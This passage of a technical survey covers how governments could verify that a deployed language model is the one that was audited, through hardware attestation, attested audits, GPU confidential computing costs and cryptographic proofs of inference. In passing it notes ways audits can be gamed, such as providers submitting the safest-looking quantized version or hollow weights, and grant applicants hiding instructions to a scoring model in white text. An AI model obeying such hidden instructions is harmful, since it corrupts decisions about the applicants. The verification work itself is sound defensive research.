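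- **The keys stay secret and the signatures hold.** If someone extracts a chip's signing key, they can sign false reports until the maker revokes it. Meta's servers create their connection keys on the 256-bit curve P-256, one of those that Valsorda recommends replacing after the December disclosures.
- **Nobody tampers with the hardware.** Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, note that the makers' guarantees exclude active tampering, such as attaching a device between the processor and its memory. A normal report also does not show where the machine is, so a verifier cannot tell a guarded data centre from a workshop. The researchers propose adding evidence from a second security chip that ties the virtual machine to a known cloud provider's hardware.
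- **The measured code is sound.** A matching measurement shows which program started, bugs included. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them severe, and considered them faults of implementation rather than of TEEs as such.
- **The reference values are right.** Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the model also keeps the list of approved hashes, and would prefer a regulator or another independent body to keep it.

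## How is an audit result tied to the model that answers?

An attestation report can show that a server loaded weights with a particular hash, but not how those weights performed in an audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links the hash to the audit result by running the audit inside a TEE. The hardware signs a record of the result, and the machine that later serves users rejects any model that does not match the record.

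### Who distrusts whom

The design assumes that the provider will not share its weights. The auditor shares its test code and questions only with the regulator, because a provider who saw them could train the model to pass. Everything runs on computers owned by someone else, and users want evidence that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One can intercept, alter or fake network traffic. The other controls the machine and can copy its memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state, or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They exclude attacks that only block the service.

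Everyone still has to trust the maker of the secure hardware. The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs made by Amazon's cloud company, AWS. AWS also runs the data centres, so the prototype gives little protection to someone who suspects AWS itself. The researchers suggest repeating each step on TEEs from several makers and letting users choose which signature to trust, but the weights or the test questions could leak from any of the extra TEEs.

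### The three protocols

Each protocol begins by attesting a new enclave, which starts from a public software image. The provider checks the signed report, then encrypts its model so that only that enclave can read it.

1. **Prepare.** The enclave decrypts the full model M, quantizes it to a smaller version M_q, and returns M_q to the provider in encrypted form. A provider can skip this step if the full model fits in the enclave.
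2. **Audit.** The provider sends M_q and the auditor sends its test code and data, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps malicious code in the test or the model from interfering with the rest. It outputs one overall result, R.
3. **Serve.** A new enclave downloads the records of the first two steps from a transparency log and receives the model from the provider. It hashes the model and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the records.

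| Protocol | What the enclave hashes | What the hardware signs | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | M and M_q | Both hashes | The signed statement that M_q came from M |
| Audit | M_q, and the test code with its data | Both hashes and R | R and the signed statement |
| Serve | M | At the start, the enclave's public key and the two earlier statements; after each answer, the hash of M, the prompt, the answer and R | The start-up statement; the user alone receives the statement about the answer |

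The published pseudocode for the audit leaves the result R out of the signed data, although according to the text the signature covers it. If an engineer copied the pseudocode, anyone could publish a genuine signature next to an invented score.

Suppose a benefits officer asks the model to explain a rule. The evidence reaches her like this:

1. Her program checks the start-up statement of the serving enclave, including the two earlier statements inside it, and encrypts her question with the enclave's public key.
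2. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement that contains the hash of M, her question, the answer and R.
3. Her program finds the same hash of M in the preparation statement, which also gives the hash of M_q.
4. It finds that hash of M_q in the audit statement, next to the hash of the test and the score.
5. It compares the hash of the test with the one the regulator approved. Without this check, a provider could write an easy test and get a genuine signature on a perfect score.

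She can keep the statement and show it to a regulator later. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company proving in court, after an accident, that an audited model was driving.

The statement has no entry for a system prompt or filters. The benchmarks in the prototype used their own system prompts, so a ministry that added different instructions would be running an untested configuration. Those instructions would have to be part of the measured image, or the designers would have to add their hash to the statement.

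The protocol also works only for tests that run as a script. Much of the work that Brundage and colleagues expect of auditors, such as reading internal documents, cannot be done inside an enclave. For that work, the auditor, rather than the hardware, would have to sign the hash of the weights. *Cove*, a later paper on audits among parties that distrust each other, criticises existing TEE schemes for requiring a new protocol for every kind of audit.

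### What the prototype cost

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages that may provoke toxic replies). They also ran the same model on servers without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a graphics chip.

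| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 8 cores | NVIDIA L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

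The paper's enclave benchmarks cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as GPU inference at $0.12. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary server, which cost $2.61. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU, so an audit that needed a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and 83 minutes on the GPU.

Most of the gap comes from running the model on CPUs, since Nitro Enclaves had no access to a GPU. The researchers expect an overhead as low as fivefold with GPUs that support confidential computing. Chantasantitam and colleagues have since run an attested evaluation on such a GPU. Running MMLU on the full-precision Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes, compared with 7.73 minutes on the same protected machine without the hashing and signing.

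The serving protocol needs a TEE for every answer. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, some of the largest AI services, including Google's Vertex AI and AWS's Bedrock, do not give customers access to inference inside a TEE through their APIs.

### Audited at 4 bits, deployed in full

The protocol lets a provider deploy a model M but audit a smaller version of it, M_q, because a small enclave may not have room for M. Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit of M_q as a valid approximation for M. The hardware's signature proves that M_q came from M, but only testing can show whether M would have earned the same score.

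The paper's own tests provide weak evidence. Outside the enclave, versions at 2, 4 and 8 bits gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500. These counts are too small to rule out a real difference, since a model with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 4% could produce 12. On MMLU, the enclave scored 7.5 points below the GPU, but the paper seems to count unreadable replies as wrong for the enclave and leave them out for the GPU. Counting them the same way for both would probably reduce the gap to two or three points. The three 4-bit runs also differed by up to four points, even though they used the same weights.

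Other studies have found larger effects, in both directions. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured toxicity before and after compression with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. A Qwen model's toxicity score fell from 56.5 to 50.4 with 4-bit AWQ and to 25.6 with 4-bit GPTQ. An audit of the GPTQ version would have found less than half the toxicity of the full model.

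*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether five models refused harmful medical requests. Meditron-7B refused 10.2% of them at 16 bits and 7.3% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.7% of its score on medical multiple-choice questions, the smallest loss of the five, but its refusals were much less robust. Matching accuracy is therefore poor evidence of matching safety. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites six earlier studies of refusals whose results point in different directions depending on the model and method, so auditors cannot apply a standard correction.

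These differences also let a provider cheat. It could try several methods in private and submit the version that looks safest, and every signature would still be valid. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the method in advance. Chantasantitam and colleagues built an attested conversion that helps enforce such a rule, because the signed data include the method, settings and tokenizer as well as the weights before and after conversion. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B this way took 813 seconds, compared with 774 without attestation.

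The simplest solution is to deploy M_q, which the serving protocol also allows. The hash in the audit record is then the hash of the model that answers. A provider that wants to deploy M should run the test on M.

### Signed facts about a model

The idea of having a TEE sign a fact about a model predates *Attestable Audits*. Providers commonly publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's training, intended uses and test results, and readers have to take them on trust. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, replaced the provider's word with property attestation. A script inside the TEE computes the figure, hashes everything it used, and has the hardware sign the result:

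Accuracy: Sign(H(model), H(test data), accuracy)

Single answer: Sign(H(model), H(input), H(output))

A verifier links statements that contain the same hash of the model, H(model), and can also link statements about the training data and settings. The accuracy figure means little if the provider chose the test data, so the design also includes certificates from an outside body vouching for a dataset.

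Duddu and colleagues built this on Intel's older SGX technology for small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Attesting accuracy added at most 0.35% to the running time. Attesting a single prediction by the smallest model took 29.67 milliseconds, about 40 times as long as the prediction itself. Attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer with it cut the extra time to 0.88 milliseconds. The paper also defines attestations for fairness and for resistance to adversarial inputs, but reports no measurements of them.

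The work by Chantasantitam and colleagues is the successor for language models. One answer from Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds with attestation instead of 15 without it, mostly because the software hashed the weights again. Attestation added only 29 seconds to a session of 50 questions, which took 256 seconds instead of 227, because one hash of the weights covered all the questions.

They also had to deal with datasets too big for protected memory. If the data stay on a disk that the operator controls, the operator could swap records after the TEE has hashed them. Their software therefore hashes each record dᵢ as it reads it, together with its position i, and multiplies the results:

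MSH = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

The multiplication is done modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The product does not depend on the order in which records are read, so the method works even when software picks them at random, but changing a record or moving it within the data changes the product. The product also differs from the ordinary hash that an auditor would publish for the same data, so statements that use the two values cannot be linked directly. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes a further attestation that links them by computing both values from one copy of the data.

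### Fine-tuning a model that the customer cannot see

An agency may pay a provider to fine-tune a closed model on the agency's own documents. The result has new weights and a new hash, and the agency cannot inspect either version. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system called AFTUNE for this case:

1. The provider publishes the hash of the base model before it signs any contract.
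2. During training, its software divides the work into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. It hashes the values at the edges of each block and sends the hashes to the customer.
3. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks at random. A TEE at the provider's site repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares the results with the recorded ones.
4. The software records answers in the same way, so the customer can later have part of an answer recalculated.

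Each block starts from values that its neighbours produced, so the checks lead back to the published hash and the customer's own data. The TEE holds only one block at a time, which is why 16 GB of protected memory was enough.

The provider commits to its hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick. If it tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who samples 10 has about a 65% chance of catching it, but only a 1% chance if it tampered with a single block.

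In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, recording slowed fine-tuning by 18–36%, depending on block size, and used 131–201 GB of storage for 2,048 training examples. It slowed answers by 4–14%. The check allows for rounding differences between machines. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, those differences were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check answers, which doubles the memory the weights need.

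AFTUNE starts from the provider's published hash, so an auditor would have to confirm that this hash belongs to the audited model. AFTUNE also protects only the customer. If the customer were a ministry whose training data taught the model to favour the head of government, every check would pass. If the ministry had to hand over that dataset, an outside auditor could still use the record to confirm whether the provider had used it.

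### Evidence for a single decision

Bicakci's scheme for AI-assisted grant scoring is only a design, with no prototype or measurements. For each application, the TEE would sign a bundle:

E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

H_orig is the hash of the file the applicant sent, and H_can is the hash of a cleaned text version. H_I is the hash of everything the model received, including the scoring rules, and H_O is the hash of its output, O. M is the measurement of the software, model and rules, A is the attestation report, and τ is a timestamp from an outside authority.

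The agency cleans the file because applicants could hide instructions to the model in white text or in the document's metadata. The cleaning software would remove invisible content and log anything suspicious. Because this software runs outside the TEE, the signature does not show that it worked properly, and an appeals board would have to repeat the cleaning on the original file. The board would also compare M with a list of approved hashes that the agency had signed and logged when it adopted the policy.

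A human panel makes the final decision and records it separately, so the bundle proves what the model advised but not why the panel agreed. The bundle also doesn't contain an audit score. The agency could add one by approving only models with the kind of audit record Schnabl and colleagues describe and putting that record in the log beside the approved hash.

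## Does attestation work for the largest models?

Schnabl et al. and Chantasantitam et al. tested attestation on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which fit on one GPU. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, too many for one GPU, so the server software splits the model across several. In tensor parallelism, a common way to do this, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs combine their partial results before starting the next layer.

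When a model is split across several GPUs, attestation has to cover every one of them, and the links between them need protection too. An operator who controlled one GPU, or could alter the traffic on a link, could change the partial results and therefore the model's answer, even if every other GPU signed a valid report.

### Which chips can protect a whole group

NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over fast links called NVLink, usually through switch chips. In Tinfoil's benchmarks, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) explain that the older Hopper chips leave this traffic unencrypted even in protected mode. Instead, the operator gives all eight GPUs in a server to one customer, so nobody else shares the links. Blackwell chips encrypt the links, and the operator can divide a server among several customers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted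 AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives eight GPUs as the limit of Blackwell's protection. According to NVIDIA, the Rubin generation extends protection to a full rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Rubin has entered production.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs, all for one customer | Not encrypted |
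| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs, or smaller groups of 1, 2 or 4 | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors | Encrypted |

A single server with eight GPUs has enough memory for many very large models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, or about 1.46 TB per server. A model with 1 TB of weights would leave about 460 GB for working data. A model too large for one server has to be split across several. Blackwell's protected mode prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually would, so data has to go from the GPU to its server's main processor, then to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a model down.

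Even within one server, some of the evidence is missing. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested B300 servers, where the operator runs a program called Fabric Manager outside the protected machine. This program decides which GPUs form a group and how the switches route their traffic. A customer can check each GPU's report and see that the links look healthy, but cannot check which version of Fabric Manager is running or what routes it has set. Encryption should stop a dishonest operator from reading the traffic, but the customer still has to trust the operator about how the group is wired.

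The reports are harder to combine for a whole rack. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, gave a conference talk in June on verifying dozens of GPUs, main processors and switches as one system. Their summary lists open problems: companies implement the checks inconsistently, standards for attestation policies have gaps, and verifiers need a way to bind all the parts together.

### How much speed protection costs

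Protection barely slows the calculations themselves. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. Delays occur when data passes between GPUs. They also occur when commands or data pass between the main processor and a GPU, because software has to encrypt them and copy them through a shared staging area. The slowdown therefore depends on how often the software makes these transfers, and published figures vary enormously. In the table, throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second. SGLang, like vLLM, is a program for serving models, and "tuned" means that engineers had adapted it to protected mode.

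| Model and parameters | Hardware | Test | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 4 B200 | Tuned SGLang, 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Same test | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Same test, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 8 B200 | Tuned SGLang, 32 requests at once, 256 tokens out | 11.1% with 4,000 tokens in, 1.9% with 32,000 | Asad and Grunseid |
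| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | B300 server | Tuned SGLang, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion | 8 B300 | Ordinary vLLM | 48% with one short request, 30% with 32 long ones | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 1 B300 | Ordinary vLLM, 128 requests at once | 14% | Yin and Wang |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1 B200 | Ordinary SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |

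Users notice the delay most when a server is nearly idle. In protected mode, Kimi K2.6 took 118% longer between tokens with a single short request and 49% longer with 32 long requests. For Qwen3 on one B200 handling 64 requests at once, protected mode raised the wait for the first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

A larger model does not necessarily lose more throughput when it is protected. Verma and Drean found that, on a single H200, protection reduced throughput by 8% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and by 1% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, because the larger model does more calculation for each crossing of the protected boundary. But a very large model needs more GPUs, which creates more traffic between them. Serving one request at a time, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal throughput when split across four GPUs and 46% across eight.

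Most of the large slowdowns come from software that nobody had adapted to protected mode. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to start a piece of work on a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in protected mode instead of 3.45. When vLLM served a 9-billion-parameter model to eight users, it issued about 185 such commands for every round of tokens, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.51-millisecond round. Software can instead record a sequence of commands on the GPU and replay it with a single command, which cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test.

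Yin and Wang attribute the loss to a different cause. In their vLLM test with 128 requests at once, they ruled out the start commands and traced the loss to small copies between processor and GPU. vLLM is designed to overlap these copies, but protected mode makes them queue. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss. Both explanations may be right for their own tests, and both causes are in software that engineers can fix. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread and, with other patches, cut the loss on a single GPU to about 1%.

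Even with fixes of this kind, encrypted links are slower than unencrypted ones. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on Blackwell, encryption reduced the speed of transfers between GPUs by 10–18%. The switches are also outside the protected area, so they can no longer add up partial results for the GPUs.

All four groups work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, though Tinfoil has published some of the least favorable results. Many of the figures come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid estimate that theirs vary randomly by about two percentage points, but they repeated the tests behind the 1.5% and 2.8–3.6% results at least five times. None of the groups tested more than eight GPUs together.

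An operator with 10,000 GPUs would need about 310 more to make up for a 3% loss and about 4,300 more to make up for a 30% loss.

### Reading and hashing one terabyte

A verifier also wants to know that the server loaded the right weights, which requires hashing them. Suppose a modern server reads 10 GB per second from its disks and one processor core computes SHA-256, a standard hash, at 2 GB per second. These are round but realistic assumptions. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying to B200 GPUs at about 10 GB per second per GPU.

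| Step for 1 TB of weights | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read from disk | 10 GB/s | 100 s |
| Hash as one long file, on one core | 2 GB/s | 500 s |
| Hash as a tree, on 16 cores | 32 GB/s | 31 s |
| Copy to eight GPUs, encrypted | 10 GB/s each | 12.5 s |

An ordinary hash has to process a file in order because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A Merkle tree divides the terabyte into about 244 million blocks of 4 KB, which cores can hash in parallel and in any order. The tree adds 7.9 GB and has four levels above the blocks, the same number as for 140 GB of weights. Publishing a separate hash for each of several dozen files also lets cores share the work, though less evenly.

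With 16 cores, hashing is faster than reading from the disk, so a server that checks blocks as they arrive could in theory finish in little more than 100 seconds. With the 80% slowdown that Tinfoil measured in practice, it would take 180 seconds. A server that hashes all the weights first and then reads them again would also take about 100 seconds longer, unless the weights stayed in memory.

The program that loads the weights can affect start-up time far more than hashing does. Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model onto a protected B300 in 287 seconds with vLLM's default method and in 8.4 seconds with their own loader, which opened several encrypted channels in advance. At those rates, sending one terabyte through a single GPU would take about 75 minutes with the default method and a little over two minutes with their loader. These times exclude starting the protected virtual machine and checking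 its report, which Asad and Grunseid also left out. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time step at start-up that does not slow down individual requests.

### Reports from 10,000 GPUs

A fleet of 10,000 Blackwell GPUs fills 1,250 eight-GPU servers. If each server runs one protected virtual machine, it produces eight GPU reports and one from the main processor, so a full round is 11,250 reports. On Hopper, also collecting evidence from the four switches in each server would add 5,000 reports. With Rubin, the fleet fills 139 racks, each with 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, which makes about 15,000 reports before counting switches.

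If every server in the Blackwell fleet attested every five minutes, the fleet would produce 3.24 million reports a day, or 37.5 per second, which computers can handle easily. A customer needs only the combined verdict for the server that handles the request. At Cohere, each virtual machine attests separately, and only machines that pass the same policy may serve encrypted traffic.

Showing that every server has been attested is harder than collecting many attestation reports. Valid reports from 1,249 servers give no information about a server that never reported. Customers who encrypt requests only to attested keys avoid this problem, because an unattested server cannot read the requests. A regulator checking the whole fleet needs an inventory of the hardware, like the ledger Apple keeps for Google's data centres. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires software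 attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors.

### Keeping a fleet attested

Servers restart after faults and updates, and Apple deliberately recycles its shared model software at short intervals. Each full restart requires loading the weights and attesting again, which is tolerable if it takes two minutes but impractical if it takes 75.

A new kernel, driver or firmware version changes the measurements, so the verifier needs new reference values before the updated servers can return to service. During a gradual update, it has to accept both old and new values, then withdraw the old ones. The patches that make protected mode fast add to this work. Asad and Grunseid found in June 2026 that these patches were not yet standard in the main serving programs, so an operator who wants low overhead may have to run a patched version that changes often.

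In protected mode, NVIDIA disables its tools for timing work inside the GPU, to prevent leaks. Engineers would therefore have less information for diagnosing a fault like the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025.

**Mixed hardware.** According to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when the article was written. A provider with such a mixture could reserve its NVIDIA servers for customers who require attestation, but it could not then move their requests to whichever chips are idle.

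**Caching.** Servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed to avoid reprocessing it in a long conversation. Protected mode can slow the return of these results to the GPU. In one test by Yin and Wang, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, though changing a setting reduced it to 413. If servers share a cache, one may also use results that another computed with a different model. That model would then influence the answer, but the answering server's report would not include it. Each cache entry therefore needs protection against tampering and a label with the hash of the model that produced it.

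Many products send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Each model needs its own approved hash, and the evidence has to show which one answered. Some servers also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The small model and the rule for accepting its predictions belong in the measured configuration, since a lax rule would let the small model generate much of the answer. In Verma and Drean's tests, this technique raised the overhead on a single GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

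### Who offers it

Attested services exist, but the best-known providers of frontier models do not offer them through their own interfaces. The clearest survey, Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026), examined four large vendors' documentation as of 22 May 2026.

| Service | Evidence available to customers |
|---|---|
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Processor and GPU evidence before any data leaves the customer, and a certificate with every response |
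| Tinfoil | A processor report that includes the root hash of the weights |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The user's device checks the server automatically |
| Meta Private Processing | The WhatsApp app checks the first server, which checks the others |
| Google Vertex AI, Amazon Bedrock | No attested inference through the API |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No documented confidential inference |

Apple's service comes closest to showing that attestation can work for advanced models at scale. NVIDIA confirms that its Blackwell GPUs, in protected mode on Google Cloud, serve models that Apple and Google built with technology from Google's Gemini family. The companies have not disclosed the service's capacity or regions, according to InfoQ (2026). Google has the hardware to sell a similar service to others. It offers attested virtual machines, and in 2026 it previewed a new type with Blackwell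 GPUs, which the certificate company DigiCert independently attests.

Closed models could also run on hardware that the customer controls. NVIDIA has published a reference design intended to let a provider install an encrypted model at a customer's site. This may suit a ministry better than a shared service, because the ministry can see which machines are in use.

### Could a law require it within three years?

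Ansari thinks vendors could meet a rule requiring attested inference within two or three years. He rated twenty ways of governing models in use on a four-step scale and placed attested inference on the second step, "near-term", because the hardware is already in commercial use and vendors only need to connect it to their model services. He sees product decisions as the obstacle. The measured losses of a few per cent on tuned software support his view, as does Apple's decision to build on the same chips.

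He is more cautious about certificates that tie each answer to its input, the weights and the protected machine. He put these on the third step, which means roughly five to ten years of research and development, and found none at the four vendors. Cohere, which was not one of the four, already attaches a certificate to each response, but its documentation describes proof of the policy, processor, GPU and software and does not mention the text of the question and answer.

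These are one author's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also judged none of the mechanisms on his list adequate against a state that runs the model itself and has the skill to cheat.

Hardware is the first obstacle to a quick mandate. A rule that covered all traffic would require Google and Amazon to add comparable protection to their own chips, or providers to move traffic from those chips to ones that have it. Models too large for eight GPUs would need Rubin racks, whose overhead none of the four groups has measured. The same rule could reduce one company's capacity by 3% and another's by 30%, depending on how well each had adapted its software. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that their top audit level, which relies on hardware attestation, was not yet feasible.

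A narrower rule for government use looks achievable within Ansari's period. A ministry can specify the chips in its contract, reserve servers for one approved model, and avoid features that complicate the evidence, such as shared caches. Even at the 30% loss measured for Kimi K2.6 on untuned software, a service that needed 70 GPUs without protection would need 100 with it.

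## Can a mathematical proof replace trust in the hardware?

Attestation depends on the chip makers being honest and competent. A cryptographic proof of inference is an attempt to remove the need to trust them. The provider sends a proof file with the answer, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer without access to the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a process in which the provider first commits to a model, then proves that the model produced each response.

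### What the proof shows

Suppose a provider has published a commitment to the weights that the auditors examined. The proof shows that the provider holds a full record of a computation, called a trace, that starts from the user's request, uses the committed weights and ends in the answer the user received. As Song points out, this is a claim about holding a valid trace and does not reveal which chip did the work. A provider could draft an answer with a model that needs less computation and produce the trace afterwards, but the trace would have to lead to the same answer, and producing it would take at least as much computation as running the audited model.

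The auditor has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the audited model, because the proof does not show this. The proof also does not show that the committed model is as large as advertised. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills much of a secret model with zeros or other trivial weights, so that a nominally large model does little computation.

### Turning a network into equations

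Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a sum of products of inputs and weights. In a proof system, the provider writes every intermediate number into a table, commits to the table with a Merkle tree, and shows that the entries satisfy the network's equations. The verifier cannot read the whole table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models of about 30 billion weights, in which the table for a 16,384-token text has about 600 billion entries.

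The main tool for avoiding that work is the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single number. Suppose a provider claims that the four committed numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17:

1. Both sides treat the numbers as values of a function, with g(0,0) = 3, g(0,1) = 5, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 7. The simplest formula that fits is g(x,y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy, which also has values at other points.
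2. The provider adds up over y and sends the result, s(x) = 8 + x. The verifier confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, and computes s(4) = 12. The provider now has to show that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 12, a sum of two terms instead of four.
4. The provider sends g(4,y) = −1 + 14y. The verifier confirms that −1 + 13 = 12, picks y = 3 and gets 41.
5. The verifier checks against the commitment that g(4,3) really is 41.

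A provider that claimed 18 would have to send a false line in step 2, such as 8 + 2x. This line meets the true one only at x = 0, so after the verifier picks 4, the provider has to defend a total of 16 when the true total is 12. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Real systems pick the random points from a very large set (about 2¹²⁴ values in Sable), which makes it practically impossible for a false claim to pass by luck.

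Some steps, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. For these steps, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in a published table of correct values. Sable needs about 700 billion such lookups for 16,384 tokens.

In practice, the software replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything the provider has committed to so far. The provider can then make the proof alone, and anyone can check it later. However, a dishonest provider can change something trivial and try again in private until the hash gives convenient choices. A zero-knowledge system also masks the numbers it reveals with random values.

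### Why floating-point arithmetic gets in the way

The equations use whole numbers modulo a prime, so totals wrap round like hours on a clock. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, and a false total that differs from the true one by exactly that amount would satisfy the equation. The provider therefore also has to prove that the numbers stay within set limits.

GPUs normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same request over 1,000 runs, even though the software always chose the most likely token. The equations in a mathematical proof, however, must define one right result for each input.

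Sable and FlashProve, which Anthropic released, solve this by replacing the model with an integer version in which a fixed rule settles every rounding step. The integer version is a slightly different model. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version disagreed with the 16-bit original about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version of its main test model, Qwen2.5-32B, disagreed with the original at 13.7% of positions. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

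If these disagreements were independent, a 100-token answer written by the 16-bit model would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching FlashProve's integer version at every position. An honest provider that wants to prove its answers token by token therefore has to serve the integer version, and the auditors have to examine that version.

### What proofs have cost

| System | Model | Proving time |
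|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one forward pass, plus 986 for the commitment |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | About 2,646 seconds per token |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

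The figures for zkLLM and ZKTorch come from Karvonen and colleagues, who also cite an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. Once an answer is finished, a single forward pass (one run of the whole text through the network) gives the model's prediction at every position, so one proof can cover the full answer, as Sable's does.

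The proofs can be small. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model, in which making a 183 kB proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. The paper's own method opens only a small part of a committed trace, and checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the method relies on the assumption that the activations of different models can be told apart.

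FlashProve is fast partly because its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts that uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Song, citing FlashProve's technical report, puts the proving time per GPU at 71–93 times the prefill time on a server with eight H100 chips. Prefill is the fast pass in which a model reads a whole text at once. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70–95 times.

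Solberg describes several limits on what a FlashProve proof covers. By default, it checks only that one token is the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if someone cuts an answer short, the remaining part still passes as a shorter answer.

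Sable checks every token, the sampling and the point at which the answer stops. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, though, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg therefore recommends the system for auditors of open-weight models.

Generating a proof with Sable takes 41–50 times as long as generating the answer, which is too slow for a busy chatbot but not for a small number of important decisions. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proving 10,000 asylum assessments of that length would cost about $640 and take up 1.4 TB of storage.

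### Proving a random sample afterwards

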